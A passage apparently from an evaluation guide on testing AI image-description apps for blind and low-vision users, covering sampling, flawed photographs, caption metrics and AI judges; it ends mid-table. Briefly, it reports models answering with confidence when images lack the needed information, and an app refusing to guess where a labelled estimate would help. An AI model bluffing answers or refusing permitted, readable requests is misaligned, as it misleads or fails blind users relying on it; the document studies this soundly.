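A person with low vision who magnifies the screen and never uses a screen reader would satisfy many clinical rules. They should often meet the functional cut-off too, because the question about seeing allows for glasses but not magnifiers. A rule that requires a screen reader would exclude them, and results from screen-reader users can't substitute for theirs. For example, the computer-use agent that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks with a magnified view than with only a keyboard.

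A person blind from birth and one who lost their sight at 70 could belong to the same group under any of the four rules. Requiring participants to use a screen reader might separate them, but only by excluding the second person if they never learned to use one. The difference could easily affect test results, because someone who has used a screen reader for decades may follow very fast speech, while someone who could see until 70 may get more out of a description full of colours. Late sight loss is not unusual. In Saito and Imahashi's sample, 77% of the people with a certificate for vision impairment were 65 or older, and 42% had received it at 65 or later. Evaluators can account for this difference by asking participants when they lost their sight and how long they have used their equipment.

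An evaluator who assigns each participant to one group has no clear place for someone with both low vision and dementia. Saito and Imahashi left out everyone with more than one certified impairment, which made their comparison cleaner. In a test of an AI product, the same choice would remove some of the people most likely to have trouble. Many people have more than one impairment. The Washington Group reports that 27% of American adults with a difficulty in one of its six areas had difficulties in several. The 1,070 disabled people in the AFB survey ticked a total of 2,135 categories of disability, or about two each.

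The evaluator could count such a person in both the low-vision results and the dementia results. The groups' shares would then add up to more than 1, so their scores would no longer combine into the aggregate score. Splitting participants into "low vision only", "dementia only", "both" and "neither" avoids this, but the number of groups doubles with each added impairment. The AFB survey's 11 categories allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, more than its 1,735 respondents, so an evaluator has to choose a few combinations that matter for the product. Low vision with dementia should be one of them for an app that reads medicine labels, because a user may hear the right dose and forget it before opening the bottle.

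A clinical rule would miss an adult who has always struggled to read but was never assessed. Self-identification would also miss them if they just think of themselves as a poor reader. The Washington Group questions would identify them only if they also had a lot of difficulty with something like concentrating. A question about access needs, such as whether they prefer to have long texts read aloud, would probably work best.

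Conditions that vary from day to day are hard to classify because most rules assign a person to a group permanently. The Washington Group found that people usually answer its questions for their normal state. Longer instructions about good and bad days did not help much, because people forgot them or didn't listen. A person whose sight is badly blurred one day in five might therefore answer "no difficulty". An evaluator can ask about the person's usual state when recruiting and their current state at each session, then sort the results by the state reported at that session. Someone who magnifies on good days and uses a screen reader on bad ones can then contribute to both sets of results. But people tend to cancel when they feel ill, so most of the results will come from good days unless the evaluator deliberately tests on bad ones.

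### What pooling hides

Evaluators often combine people with different impairments into one "disabled" group because each separate group is small. The AFB respondents' ratings of self-driving cars show how this can affect results.

| Riders | Number | Fully accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled | 71 | 75% |
| All disabled | 94 | 65% |
| Blind or low-vision (BLV) | 35 | 49% |
| Other disabled | 59 | 75% |

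The difference between disabled and nondisabled riders was not statistically significant, so someone who compared only those two groups might have concluded that the cars served both about equally well. The larger gap between BLV and sighted riders was significant. Silverman and colleagues give no figure for the other disabled riders, but it can be calculated from the numbers they report. About 61 of the 94 disabled riders (65%) called the ride fully accessible, including 17 of the 35 BLV riders, which leaves about 44 of the other 59 (75%). These other riders were as satisfied as the nondisabled ones, and the 65% figure is too low for them and too high for the BLV riders.

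The pooled figure also depends on each group's share of the pool. BLV people made up 37% of the disabled riders. With the Census Bureau's yes-or-no questions, people with serious difficulty seeing were about a fifth of all those with a disability. If the AFB riders had had the same mix, the pooled figure would have been about 70%, even with the same outcomes within each group.

Smaller pools can also hide differences. One rider in a power wheelchair said most self-driving cars were not designed for someone who has to get the chair in and out alone. The 75% for other disabled riders could conceal a much lower figure for wheelchair users. Even "BLV" may be too broad, since a person with some sight might spot the waiting car that a blind person can't find. The smallest groups barely affect the overall result. If all nine AFB respondents with an intellectual disability had found a product unusable,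 the result for the 1,070 disabled respondents would have changed by less than one percentage point.

Pooling people with different impairments does no harm when they all face the same obstacle. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot works without a mouse can reasonably combine blind people with sighted people whose hands shake too much to use one.

### How recruitment narrows a group

The people who take part in a study are often a much narrower group than its eligibility rules allow. AFB did more than most to avoid this. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop its survey, which was in plain language, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Even so, 72% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree and 84% were employed.

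These figures include the 665 nondisabled respondents, but that alone can't explain why they are so high. Even if every nondisabled respondent had a degree and a job, at least 55% of the disabled respondents must have had a degree and at least 74% must have had a job. In Rennane and Morris's national sample, only 18% of the people who called themselves disabled had a degree, and 27% were working. The gap may be partly because AFB surveyed only people who use AI, and partly because of how it recruited them.

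Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about using AI to identify household products. They recruited through their own email lists and those of the American Foundation for the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind. Participants had to be adults in the United States, speak English, use a screen reader and regularly use AI to describe images. Seventy-two (84%) had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 8 were 65 or older.

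Some of these conditions make sense, because people who have never used AI descriptions can't say what goes wrong with them. The screen-reader requirement is more debatable, since people who use magnification may also need help with the small print on a packet. Because of these conditions, the finding that about 77% of participants used AI at least weekly to identify products can't be generalized to all blind and low-vision people.

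It is hard to tell whether a narrow sample raises or lowers a product's score. Experienced users may take better photographs and ask clearer questions, which would raise it, but they may also attempt harder tasks and notice more mistakes, which would lower it. Giving older participants more statistical weight can correct part of the problem, though a result that rests on eight people is very uncertain. Weighting cannot account for people the rules exclude, because they gave no answers. To include people who only use magnification, or who lost their sight late and never joined a blindness organisation, an evaluator has to recruit elsewhere, for instance through eye clinics and clubs for older people.

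## Testing on photographs taken by blind users

The easiest photographs to get for testing an image-description model are on the web. These tend to be sharp, upright and centred on their subject, because someone looked at them before posting them. A blind person can't check a picture that way, so a label they photograph may be blurred, upside down or half out of the frame. The picture may also show something that few people post, such as a Braille note-taker.

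Two public collections let evaluators test on pictures and videos taken by blind people. VizWiz comes from a phone app that let blind users send a photograph and a spoken question to sighted helpers. Researchers released more than 31,000 of these pictures in 2018, and others have since added captions, object labels and notes on picture quality. ORBIT has 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects, filmed by 67 blind and low-vision people. The videos show the objects both alone ("clean") and among other things ("clutter").

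### An early test on CLIP

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) used both collections to test CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP converts a picture and each label on a list into numbers, then picks the label whose numbers are closest to the picture's. It is old now, but developers built many other systems on it. The researchers tested 25 variants, each trained on between 80 million and 3.8 billion captioned pictures.

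Choosing one label out of 486 is harder than choosing one out of 20, so a collection with more types of object would look harder for that reason alone. To avoid this, the researchers built tasks of the same size from every collection:

1. Draw N types of object at random.
2. Draw M pictures of each type.
3. Have CLIP choose among the N labels for each picture.
4. Repeat this for T sets of objects and average all T × N × M results.

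CLIP's accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on VizWiz and ORBIT than on COCO and Open Images, two collections of web photographs. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best variant to 22.8 for the worst.

The objects were part of the problem. ORBIT includes 55 objects that assist blind people, including 42 that only blind people use, such as guide canes. Massiceti and colleagues had CLIP identify each of the 55 by choosing between its correct label and 19 labels for ordinary objects. They then repeated the test with ordinary objects as the right answer.

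| Objects | Correct when alone | Correct among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| All that assist blind people | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 50.9% |

The gap in CLIP's performance between assistive and ordinary objects was 17.1 points when objects were filmed on their own and 25.1 points when they were filmed in clutter. The paper's text gives 21.1 points for objects on their own, but that is the average of the two conditions. CLIP did worst on Braille note-takers, talking-book players and devices that warn when a cup is nearly full.

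This is better evidence than the 15-point gap because both kinds of object come from the same group of blind and low-vision people. With blur, lighting and other picture flaws held constant, CLIP was still 29 points less accurate on the objects that only blind people use, so those flaws don't explain the difference.

The researchers suspected that CLIP had rarely come across assistive objects in training, so they searched the captions of three large training collections. The average search term for an assistive object appeared about 16 times less often than the average term for an ordinary one. That figure probably exaggerates how rare assistive objects are, because each kind had about 15 search terms, compared with two for each ordinary kind, and the more obscure synonyms lower the average. When mentions are counted per kind of object instead, ordinary objects come up only about twice as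 often. This second figure understates the difference, since 15 terms catch more mentions than two.

Training on more pictures made CLIP more accurate on both assistive and ordinary objects, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Giving it five example pictures of each object helped much more. For objects shown on their own, accuracy rose to 86.2% for assistive objects and 88.3% for ordinary ones, which nearly closed the gap. In cluttered scenes, accuracy was 54.5% and 69.1%, and even 40 examples did not narrow the gap. The cluttered videos are closer to how people use such an app at home, so five examples only partly solve the problem. The examples also worked far better in CLIP variants trained on more than a billion pictures.

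The words blind people use can affect how accurate a model is, as can the photographs they take. They often describe objects by touch, for example as a "plastic cup" where a sighted person might say "yellow mug". CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour than when it gave its material. An evaluator who pairs blind people's photographs with sighted people's descriptions would miss this difference.

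### Household products

Garg and colleagues tested four vision-language models on photographs of household products from VizWiz. The blind and low-vision people in their survey had complained most about descriptions that left out something important. One was told that a packet contained "beans" but not which kind. Another was told that a can of pears was "canned peaches". The reverse mistake would be dangerous, because her husband is very allergic to peaches.

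The researchers started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs. Five crowdworkers had tried to caption each one and noted any flaws, such as blur, bad framing or rotation.

| Selection step | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| At least three crowdworkers could describe the picture, and it contained text | 14,398 |
| At least four agreed that it had no flaws, or that it had one | 2,599 clean, 5,432 flawed |
| It showed a single packaged product | 729 clean, 1,696 flawed |
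| The researchers were sure what the product was | 729 clean, 1,130 flawed |

For each of the remaining 1,859 photographs, a researcher wrote down the product, brand and variety (for example, kidney beans, Great Value, light red), and a second researcher checked the entry. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute's Molmo 72B. All four got the same instructions.

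Four researchers then judged all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. They did not trust automatic caption metrics, which can give a good score to a caption that names the wrong flavour. A caption counted as correct only if it had all the recorded details and no serious mistake.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
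| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Testing only on clean photographs would have made GPT-4.1 look almost perfect and hidden how far the two open models fell behind. Llama, for example, trailed GPT-4.1 by 12 points on clean photographs and by 31 on flawed ones.

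Many of the wrong captions were specific and plausible. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and included the colours of the lettering. GPT-4.1 misidentified a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper Zero.

To separate the effects of the flaws, Garg and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each flaw changes the odds of a correct caption (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Across the four models, blur lowered the odds by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. A large fall in odds can mean a much smaller fall in accuracy. In a separate regression for GPT-4.1, for example, blur lowered the odds by 94%, from about 61 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1, which means the share of correct captions fell from 98% to 79%.

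The regression also shows that a second flaw lowers accuracy less when a photograph already has one. If blur and bad framing each lowered accuracy as much together as they do alone, GPT-4.1 would be right on only about 24% of photographs with both flaws, but it was right on 71%.

Gemini's biggest problem was bad framing, and Molmo's was rotation. Turning the picture upright before passing it to the model might therefore help an app that runs on Molmo a lot, and one that runs on Gemini less.

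The researchers treated each flaw as either present or absent, so the regression can't distinguish slight blur from severe blur. If the blurred photographs had more severe flaws than the rotated ones, blur would look like the worse problem even if equally severe blur and rotation affected the models equally.

### The mix of photographs

GPT-4.1 correctly described 718 of the 729 clean photographs and 846 of the 1,130 flawed ones, for a pooled score of 84.1% (1,564 of 1,859). The pooled score depends on the mix of clean and flawed photographs, which the researchers' selection rules determined, so it may differ from GPT-4.1's accuracy on blind people's product photographs in general. Clean photographs made up 39% of the test. If they had made up 80%, the same model would have scored 93.8%, and if they had made up 20%, it would have scored 79.6%. The researchers had good reason to include many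 flawed photographs, since they wanted to study the flaws, and they reported the two scores separately.

The true share of clean photographs can't be worked out from their selection either. The researchers left out 6,367 (44%) of the 14,398 photographs that passed the first step, because these were neither clearly clean nor clearly flawed. The omitted photographs probably had mild flaws, which may be very common in everyday use.

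*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) drew its test cases from ordinary use. Twenty blind and low-vision people used a description app running on GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, and submitted 551 diary entries over two weeks. The app's descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong.

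The high score for descriptions is consistent with the results for product photographs. A description can match what a sighted person would say about a scene but omit the variety of beans, which Garg and colleagues required. The diary participants were also all experienced with such apps, and may have taken better pictures than most. The number of diary entries per person ranged from 5 to 62, so the people who made the most entries influenced the results far more than the others. An evaluator can correct this by averaging each person's results before averaging across people.

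### Photographs that nobody could recognise

Garg and colleagues excluded photographs that people could not recognise. A picture could enter the test only if most crowdworkers could describe it. In the last step, the researchers dropped another 566 flawed photographs, a third of those remaining, because they could not agree or be certain what the product was.

This was reasonable for their purpose, because nobody can mark a caption as correct without a known right answer. But a blind person who takes one of the excluded pictures still needs help, and the 74.9% covers only flawed photographs that a sighted person could identify, sometimes after searching for the product online. If GPT-4.1 had failed on all 566 excluded photographs, its score on flawed photographs would have been 846 out of 1,696, or 50%. It may well have recognised some of them, so the real figure is probably higher.

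An evaluator can keep such photographs in the test by counting a request for another picture as the correct response. The question-answering version of VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the photograph, and *HalluPrism* (2026) used it with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" to those questions. This catches a model that guesses, but a refusal alone doesn't help a blind user take a better picture. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues said, "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

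### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all four that Garg and colleagues tested, and a current model would very probably score above 74.9% on the flawed photographs. There appears to be no published test of today's leading models on still photographs taken by blind people. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) used VizWiz pictures but mainly tested small open models that were already outdated.

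The closest test, *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses 530 videos that blind people posted online and 231 in which trained annotators imitated blind people. GPT-5, which is no longer current, scored 62.9 out of 100 for answering questions about the videos, compared with 56.6 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also marked the answers, including its own, so its lead may be partly due to a bias towards its own wording.

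The same test measured whether a model warns the user that the picture is bad. GPT-5 scored 25.7 on noticing that something was blocking the camera and 42.9 on other abnormal camera images. Those scores also depend on giving the warning at the right moment in a video, which is harder than judging one photograph.

Two other recent tests added artificial flaws to images. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) had 14 models name the object in greyscale photographs at increasing levels of blur. Every model got worse, including the most advanced ones, and none tolerated more blur than people with normal vision did. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models on scientific figures and found that rotation was the most damaging change, lowering scores on its measure of description quality by an average of 19.4 points.

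Given these results, picture quality probably still matters, even with better models. The results can't show how often a current model would misread a blurred medicine label, because the test images, such as a grey silhouette of a car or a graph turned on its side, are very different from a label. Rotation was the least harmful of the three main flaws in the product photographs but the most harmful flaw in the scientific figures, so how the flaws rank also depends on what the pictures show.

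An evaluator could run the missing test fairly easily, since Garg and colleagues published their annotated photographs. But VizWiz has been public since 2018, and a newer model may have trained on some of its pictures and captions. Adding a few hundred new photographs from blind people would show whether the score on the old ones is inflated.

### Adjusting for picture quality

If an app is less accurate for blind users and their photographs have more flaws, an evaluator can report the accuracy gap as it is or adjust it for picture quality. In an invented example, the app is correct on 98.5% of clean photographs and 74.9% of flawed ones, whoever took them.

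| | Blind users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs with flaws | 60% | 10% |
| Score on clean photographs | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Score on flawed photographs | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Overall score | 84.3% | 96.1% |

The unadjusted gap is 11.8 points. To adjust it, the evaluator recalculates the sighted users' score as if 60% of their photographs had flaws. This gives 0.4 × 98.5 + 0.6 × 74.9 = 84.3%, the same as the blind users' score, so the adjusted gap is zero.

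The adjusted figure shows the developer that the whole gap comes from the number of flawed photographs, so the developer should make the model better at reading them or help users take clearer ones. Suppose instead that the app got only 65% of blind users' flawed photographs right. Its overall score on their photographs would be 78.4% and the unadjusted gap would be 17.7 points, of which 5.9 would remain after adjustment. Those 5.9 points would need another explanation, such as more severe flaws or objects the model has rarely seen.

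Even when the adjusted gap is zero, the app can serve blind people less well than sighted people. In the first example, blind users get a wrong answer for about one photograph in six, compared with one in 26 for sighted users. The adjustment removes the effect of difficulty in taking clear photographs, which is part of the disadvantage the evaluation was meant to measure.

Blind people can't easily avoid taking poor photographs by trying harder. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. Most needed two or three attempts per product. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph was not good enough.

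Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, showed that even the best possible model will usually score differently for different groups if the groups' data differ. They studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, but the reasoning also applies to photographs. No model can read a label that is outside the frame, so a gap in scores between blind and sighted users doesn't by itself prove that a developer could have built a better model.

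Their method of adjustment works like the example, except that they compare a subgroup with the whole population:

adjusted difference = subgroup's score − population's score, reweighted to the subgroup's mix

The evaluator can choose any factor for the mix, such as picture quality. If the result is close to zero, differences in that factor can account for the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that this adjustment can make a bad model look fine. Suppose the app in the example failed on every flawed photograph, from blind and sighted users alike. It would score 39.4% for blind users and 88.7% for sighted users, yet the adjusted gap would be zero. The adjusted gap doesn't show whether a model fails on blurred pictures because nobody could read them or because its developer never trained it on such pictures.

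They therefore recommend reporting adjusted results alongside the ordinary scores for each group, and choosing what to adjust for based on what is likely to cause the differences. For a description app, the unadjusted gap should come first because it is the one users experience. The adjusted gap can then help explain it.

Adjustment, such as giving more weight to the flawed photographs that remain, also can't make up for photographs that are missing from the test. Pfohl and colleagues show that if how the data were selected is related to the outcome, both kinds of comparison can mislead unless the evaluator knows how the selection worked. The product test has this problem because it left out photographs that people found impossible to recognise, which are probably also hard for models.

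### Two collections are not two groups of people

Neither of the two main studies can be used to measure a gap between blind and sighted users. Garg and colleagues compared clean and flawed photographs, all taken by blind people, so GPT-4.1's drop of almost 24 points measures the effect of the flaws. They did not test the model on sighted people's photographs of the same products.

Massiceti and colleagues compared blind people's pictures with web photographs, which aren't a fair sample of what sighted people take. A sighted person who photographs a label in a dark cupboard may also get a blurred picture, but won't post it online. Comparing with web photographs therefore probably makes the gap between blind and sighted users of the same app look larger than it is.

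The collections also differ in ways unrelated to sight. They contain different objects, and different people labelled them for different purposes. Although the tasks were the same size, the choices may not have been equally hard, because 20 objects from one collection may look more alike than 20 from another.

Results differed between the two collections of photographs taken by blind people. Blur lowered CLIP's accuracy by 11 points in ORBIT but by only 1 point in VizWiz. Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but raised it in ORBIT, because ORBIT participants followed instructions to hold the phone close to the object and then move it away while filming. Their badly framed pictures were therefore often close-ups, in which the object was easier to recognise. Someone who tested only on ORBIT might have concluded that blind people's framing doesn't matter.

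To compare blind and sighted users, an evaluator would ask both groups to photograph the same products at home with the same app. Any difference in the AI system's scores on the two sets of photos would then come mostly from how each group takes pictures. But this test would leave out objects that sighted people don't own, such as Braille note-takers and guide canes, so each participant should also photograph things they had wanted described that week.

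## What counts as a good image description

An evaluator can mark a product name right or wrong by looking at the packet. A description of a street or a living room is harder to mark, because two people can describe the same room truthfully without mentioning any of the same things. Developers often use automatic metrics, which are formulas that can score thousands of descriptions without anyone reading them. But a high score doesn't mean that a description would help a blind person, or even that it names the right medicine.

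### Comparing the wording

The older metrics compare a description with a reference description that a person wrote for the same picture. BLEU, which came from machine translation, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that the two texts share:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the description's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on. B lowers the score of descriptions shorter than the reference. If the reference has r words and the description has c, B is 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

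Suppose a blind person photographs a box of medicine, and the reference description is "a white box of amlodipine 5 mg tablets on a wooden table". Amlodipine lowers blood pressure. One app misidentifies the drug as amiloride, a diuretic, while another gives only the correct name and dose.

| Description | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a white box of amiloride 5 mg tablets on a wooden table" | 11/12, 9/11, 7/10, 5/9 | 1 | 0.73 |
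| "amlodipine 5 mg tablets" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The description with the wrong medicine scores more than five times as high. Adding a second reference that gave only the name and dose would raise the correct description's score to 1, but the wrong one would still score 0.73 because its words would still match the first reference. Some later metrics give more weight to rare words, which helps with drug names, but they still measure how closely a description resembles what somebody else chose to write.

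### Comparing the text with the picture

Newer metrics do without a reference and have a vision-language model compare the description with the picture directly. CLIPScore, for example, takes the numbers that CLIP produces for the picture (u) and for the description (v), and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is one number for the whole description. If the description gets everything about the white box and the wooden table right, a wrong drug name may change v only slightly.

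These metrics can often detect a single obvious mistake. The FOIL test pairs a correct caption with one that has a single mismatch with the picture. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, report that CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher in 87.2% of pairs, and a similar metric, BLIP-S, did so in 95.1%. However, the wrong caption can still get a high score, and a real app produces only one description at a time. The name on a medicine box is also harder to make out than most objects because it is in small print.

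Evaluators can test a metric before they rely on it. *ContextRef* (2023), a benchmark for metrics that work without reference descriptions, includes ten checks that alter the description, the picture or the context. Someone testing a label-reading app could similarly change the drug, dose or flavour in correct descriptions and see how far the score falls.

### How well the metrics match blind people's preferences

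In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) found in studies with sighted and BLV participants that what people value in a description depends on where the picture appears. A photograph of a man in a straw hat mending a bicycle might illustrate an article about hats or one about bicycles, and a reader needs different details in each case. CLIPScore receives only the picture and the description, so it gives the same description the same score in both articles. Kreiss and colleagues concluded that metrics that ignore context were not good enough for judging image descriptions. They also built a version of CLIPScore that takes context into account, and it agreed better with people's judgements.

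Kim and colleagues later compared several metrics with blind and low-vision people's ratings of descriptions meant to help them get somewhere, such as into a particular shop. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether a metric's scores and people's ratings put each pair of descriptions in the same order. Tau is 1 if the order matches for every pair, 0 if it matches as often as it differs, and −1 if it never matches.

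| Metric | Agreement with ratings of ordinary captions | Agreement with BLV people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| LongCLIP-S | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| PAC-S | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| BLIP-S | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.51 means that CLIPScore picked the same description as the people in about 76% of pairs. It agreed with the BLV raters in about 49% of pairs, no better than chance. A context-aware version of CLIPScore did no better, with a tau of −0.05.

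These results show that a metric's success with ordinary captions is a poor guide to whether it can judge walking directions for a blind person. They don't prove that blind and sighted people want different things, because the two columns also differ in what people rated. The ordinary captions are short, while the descriptions for BLV people are long lists of directions, which CLIP handles poorly. Sighted people rating the same directions might have disagreed with CLIPScore just as much. The BLV ratings also came from only eight people.

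The eight raters liked a short overview followed by details, and they wanted directions and distances in metres or steps instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. They disagreed about how much detail to include. They tended to prefer descriptions that a person had edited, even without knowing which ones those were. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) similarly reports that participants did not consistently prefer GPT-4o's descriptions, despite the model's potential for refining them.

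Somebody has to check accuracy separately, since a blind person can't tell from the description alone whether a door is four steps to the left.

### Tests that start from what users need

An evaluator can start by finding out what people want described instead of looking for a better formula. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a test that researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University built this way. They had found that existing tests mostly used clear pictures taken by sighted people, with short questions and obvious answers. So they wrote a questionnaire with the help of blind and visually impaired people, revised it over two rounds and received answers from 106 people. They removed the answers of anyone without a visual impairment and sorted the rest into themes.

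The researchers turned the themes into five subtests and gave them to 13 freely available models. The tasks included reading packaging and Braille, describing pictures in messages, recognising assistive devices and answering questions about short videos. The researchers deliberately included some pictures and videos that lacked the information needed for an answer, so the right response was to decline.

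The models did best on simple questions about clear pictures. Most struggled to read Braille from a photograph, and they recognised everyday objects more readily than assistive devices, as CLIP did. Several could describe a culturally specific picture in general terms but missed the names, symbols or text that carried its meaning. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead authors, says the models answered the hardest questions most confidently, even when the picture held too little information. Hildebrandt's article gives no scores, so it's unclear how large these differences were. Newer models may do better.

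*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Texas, examined what happens after the first description. Eleven blind people used Be My AI for five set tasks in a laboratory and then for ten days in their daily lives. In the 363 everyday interactions, the median length of what users typed or dictated was 10 words, and the median length of the app's responses was 160. In the laboratory, the medians were 20 and 242 words. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reported the Maryland finding that the app often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need.

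Part of the problem was Be My AI's interface, which described the first photograph before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had to listen to a lot of information she did not want. Letting her send her question with the photograph might have fixed this, but a more accurate model would not have.

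Long descriptions also left things out. In about 40% of interactions, participants asked for more information after the first description. For example, one description mentioned several decorative pillows on a sofa but not their colour, so the user had to ask. In about another 20%, participants asked the app to read a particular piece of text. Shortening every description would therefore save time but might make people ask more questions.

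The participants judged most of their interactions successful, including 83% of those in which they wrote up to 60 words of follow-up, but a few of them had accepted wrong answers about things like microwave controls. They were also in no hurry in about 85% of interactions, and someone trying to catch a bus would probably have been less patient with 160 words.

### AI judges

An AI judge can consider the user's request along with the picture and the description, which CLIPScore in its usual form can't do. Kim and colleagues built one for walking directions, called VL-GUIDE-S. They took a vision-language model and added a layer that outputs a score instead of text. In training, they adjusted the model to make the following sum as small as possible:

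(r₁ − h₁)² + (r₂ − h₂)² + … + (rₙ − hₙ)²

where r is the model's score for each example and h is the score people gave it. A second layer then predicts separate scores for criteria such as safety and conciseness. The judge is fast because it doesn't write out its reasons. An ordinary AI judge took 90 hours to score 14,000 captions, and the new design cut this by 97.8%, to about two hours.

The aim was to judge descriptions by what BLV people need, but they supplied only a small part of the data.

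| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Rating early descriptions to find out what matters | 8 BLV people |
| Writing requests such as "enter the market" | GPT-4o mini, with 24 sighted people checking and adding to them |
| Scoring descriptions for the test set | 25 sighted people |
| Scoring about 1,570 descriptions for training | GPT-4o mini |

Before the walking directions, the judge also trained on people's ratings of ordinary captions and AI-generated images.

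Sighted people can't say how a description feels to a blind person, so the researchers replaced the blind and low-vision raters' criteria with ones a sighted person could check against the picture. Sighted raters judged whether a description's directions and distances were right, instead of whether someone could act on it, and whether it was safe and free of invented details, instead of whether it would frighten someone. These checks are sensible, but a judge whose ratings match the sighted raters' has only learned to apply the checklist. Its ratings of which description is more useful may still differ from blind people's.

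The results suggest this is a real problem. On ordinary captions, the best version of VL-GUIDE-S reached a tau of 0.59 with human ratings. A small early version reached 0.10 with the blind and low-vision people's own ratings, almost the same as BLIP-S, the metric it was based on. Excluding ties, this early version ranked about 55% of pairs the same way they did. Kim and colleagues decided it was not good enough and moved to larger models, but they describe the final judge's performance on their walking data as limited too.

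Part of the test may also be too easy. In 722 pairs, the judge chose between a description that a person had corrected and a model's description with a low score. The judge could get many of these right by recognising how people write, without checking the directions.

One of the paper's examples shows why ratings by sighted people should be treated with caution. The description tells the user to "turn left in the 1 o'clock direction", although one o'clock is to the right, and someone following it could end up in the road. On a scale from 0 to 1, the description scored 0.58 for direction but 0.83 for safety and 0.67 overall.

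The judge also hasn't been trained to handle bad photographs. Kim and colleagues kept only pictures sighted people could make out, arguing that the degraded images in older collections don't reflect modern cameras. But unreadable packaging was a common cause of failure in the Maryland study, published a year later.

An AI judge like this could reasonably pick out descriptions for people to check, but it is not accurate enough to decide which of two apps serves blind people better.

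### Five separate scores

A single score can't show whether a description was wrong, incomplete or just too long, and a developer would fix each of these in a different way. Garg and colleagues' rule for product captions, for instance, counts a missing flavour and a wrong brand equally as failures. An evaluator could record five things separately:

| Score | What to record |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the statements in the answer are true |
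| Omission | Whether the answer leaves out what the person asked for |
| Severity | What would probably happen if the person acted on an error |
| Length | The number of words before the requested information, and in total |
| Declining | How often the system declines when the photograph is unreadable, and how often when it is readable |

Sighted people can check whether a description is correct, preferably by looking at the object itself, since a photograph may be too blurred to tell. To judge omissions, the evaluator needs to know what the blind person wanted to find out. Participants can easily note this with each photograph, as those in the Maryland study did.

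Severity also depends on the goal. Mistaking tomato soup for chicken soup is a nuisance for most people but serious for someone with a dietary restriction. Errors can also cause harm unrelated to health. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant in the AFB survey whose AI tool misread tax forms in ways that "would have caused serious tax filing mistakes". BLV people should help define what counts as a severe error.

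Counting the words before the requested information is fairer than setting a maximum length. If someone asks for an expiry date, an answer that starts with the date and continues for 100 words does little harm, because the listener can stop it. If the date comes at the end, the listener has to hear everything else first.

Evaluations should report how often a system declines to answer for unreadable and readable photographs separately, because a system that never answers would get a perfect score on the unreadable ones. Be My AI avoided guessing measurements, even when one participant asked, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" A rough estimate, clearly labelled as one, would probably have been more useful to that person than no answer. When people wanted advice about medicines, it referred them to a professional, which the researchers considered appropriate. But refusing to read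 out the dose printed on a box should count against a system if the print is legible.

Declining to answer is more useful when it leads to a better photograph. In about 16% of the everyday interactions in the Maryland study, the first picture did not contain the answer, and sending more pictures solved the problem in about two-thirds of these cases. But one participant asked Be My AI how to photograph a bottle, tried many angles and distances, and never got a clear picture.

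### When severe errors count more

Suppose two apps each answer 1,000 questions about readable packages. These figures are invented.

| Result | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
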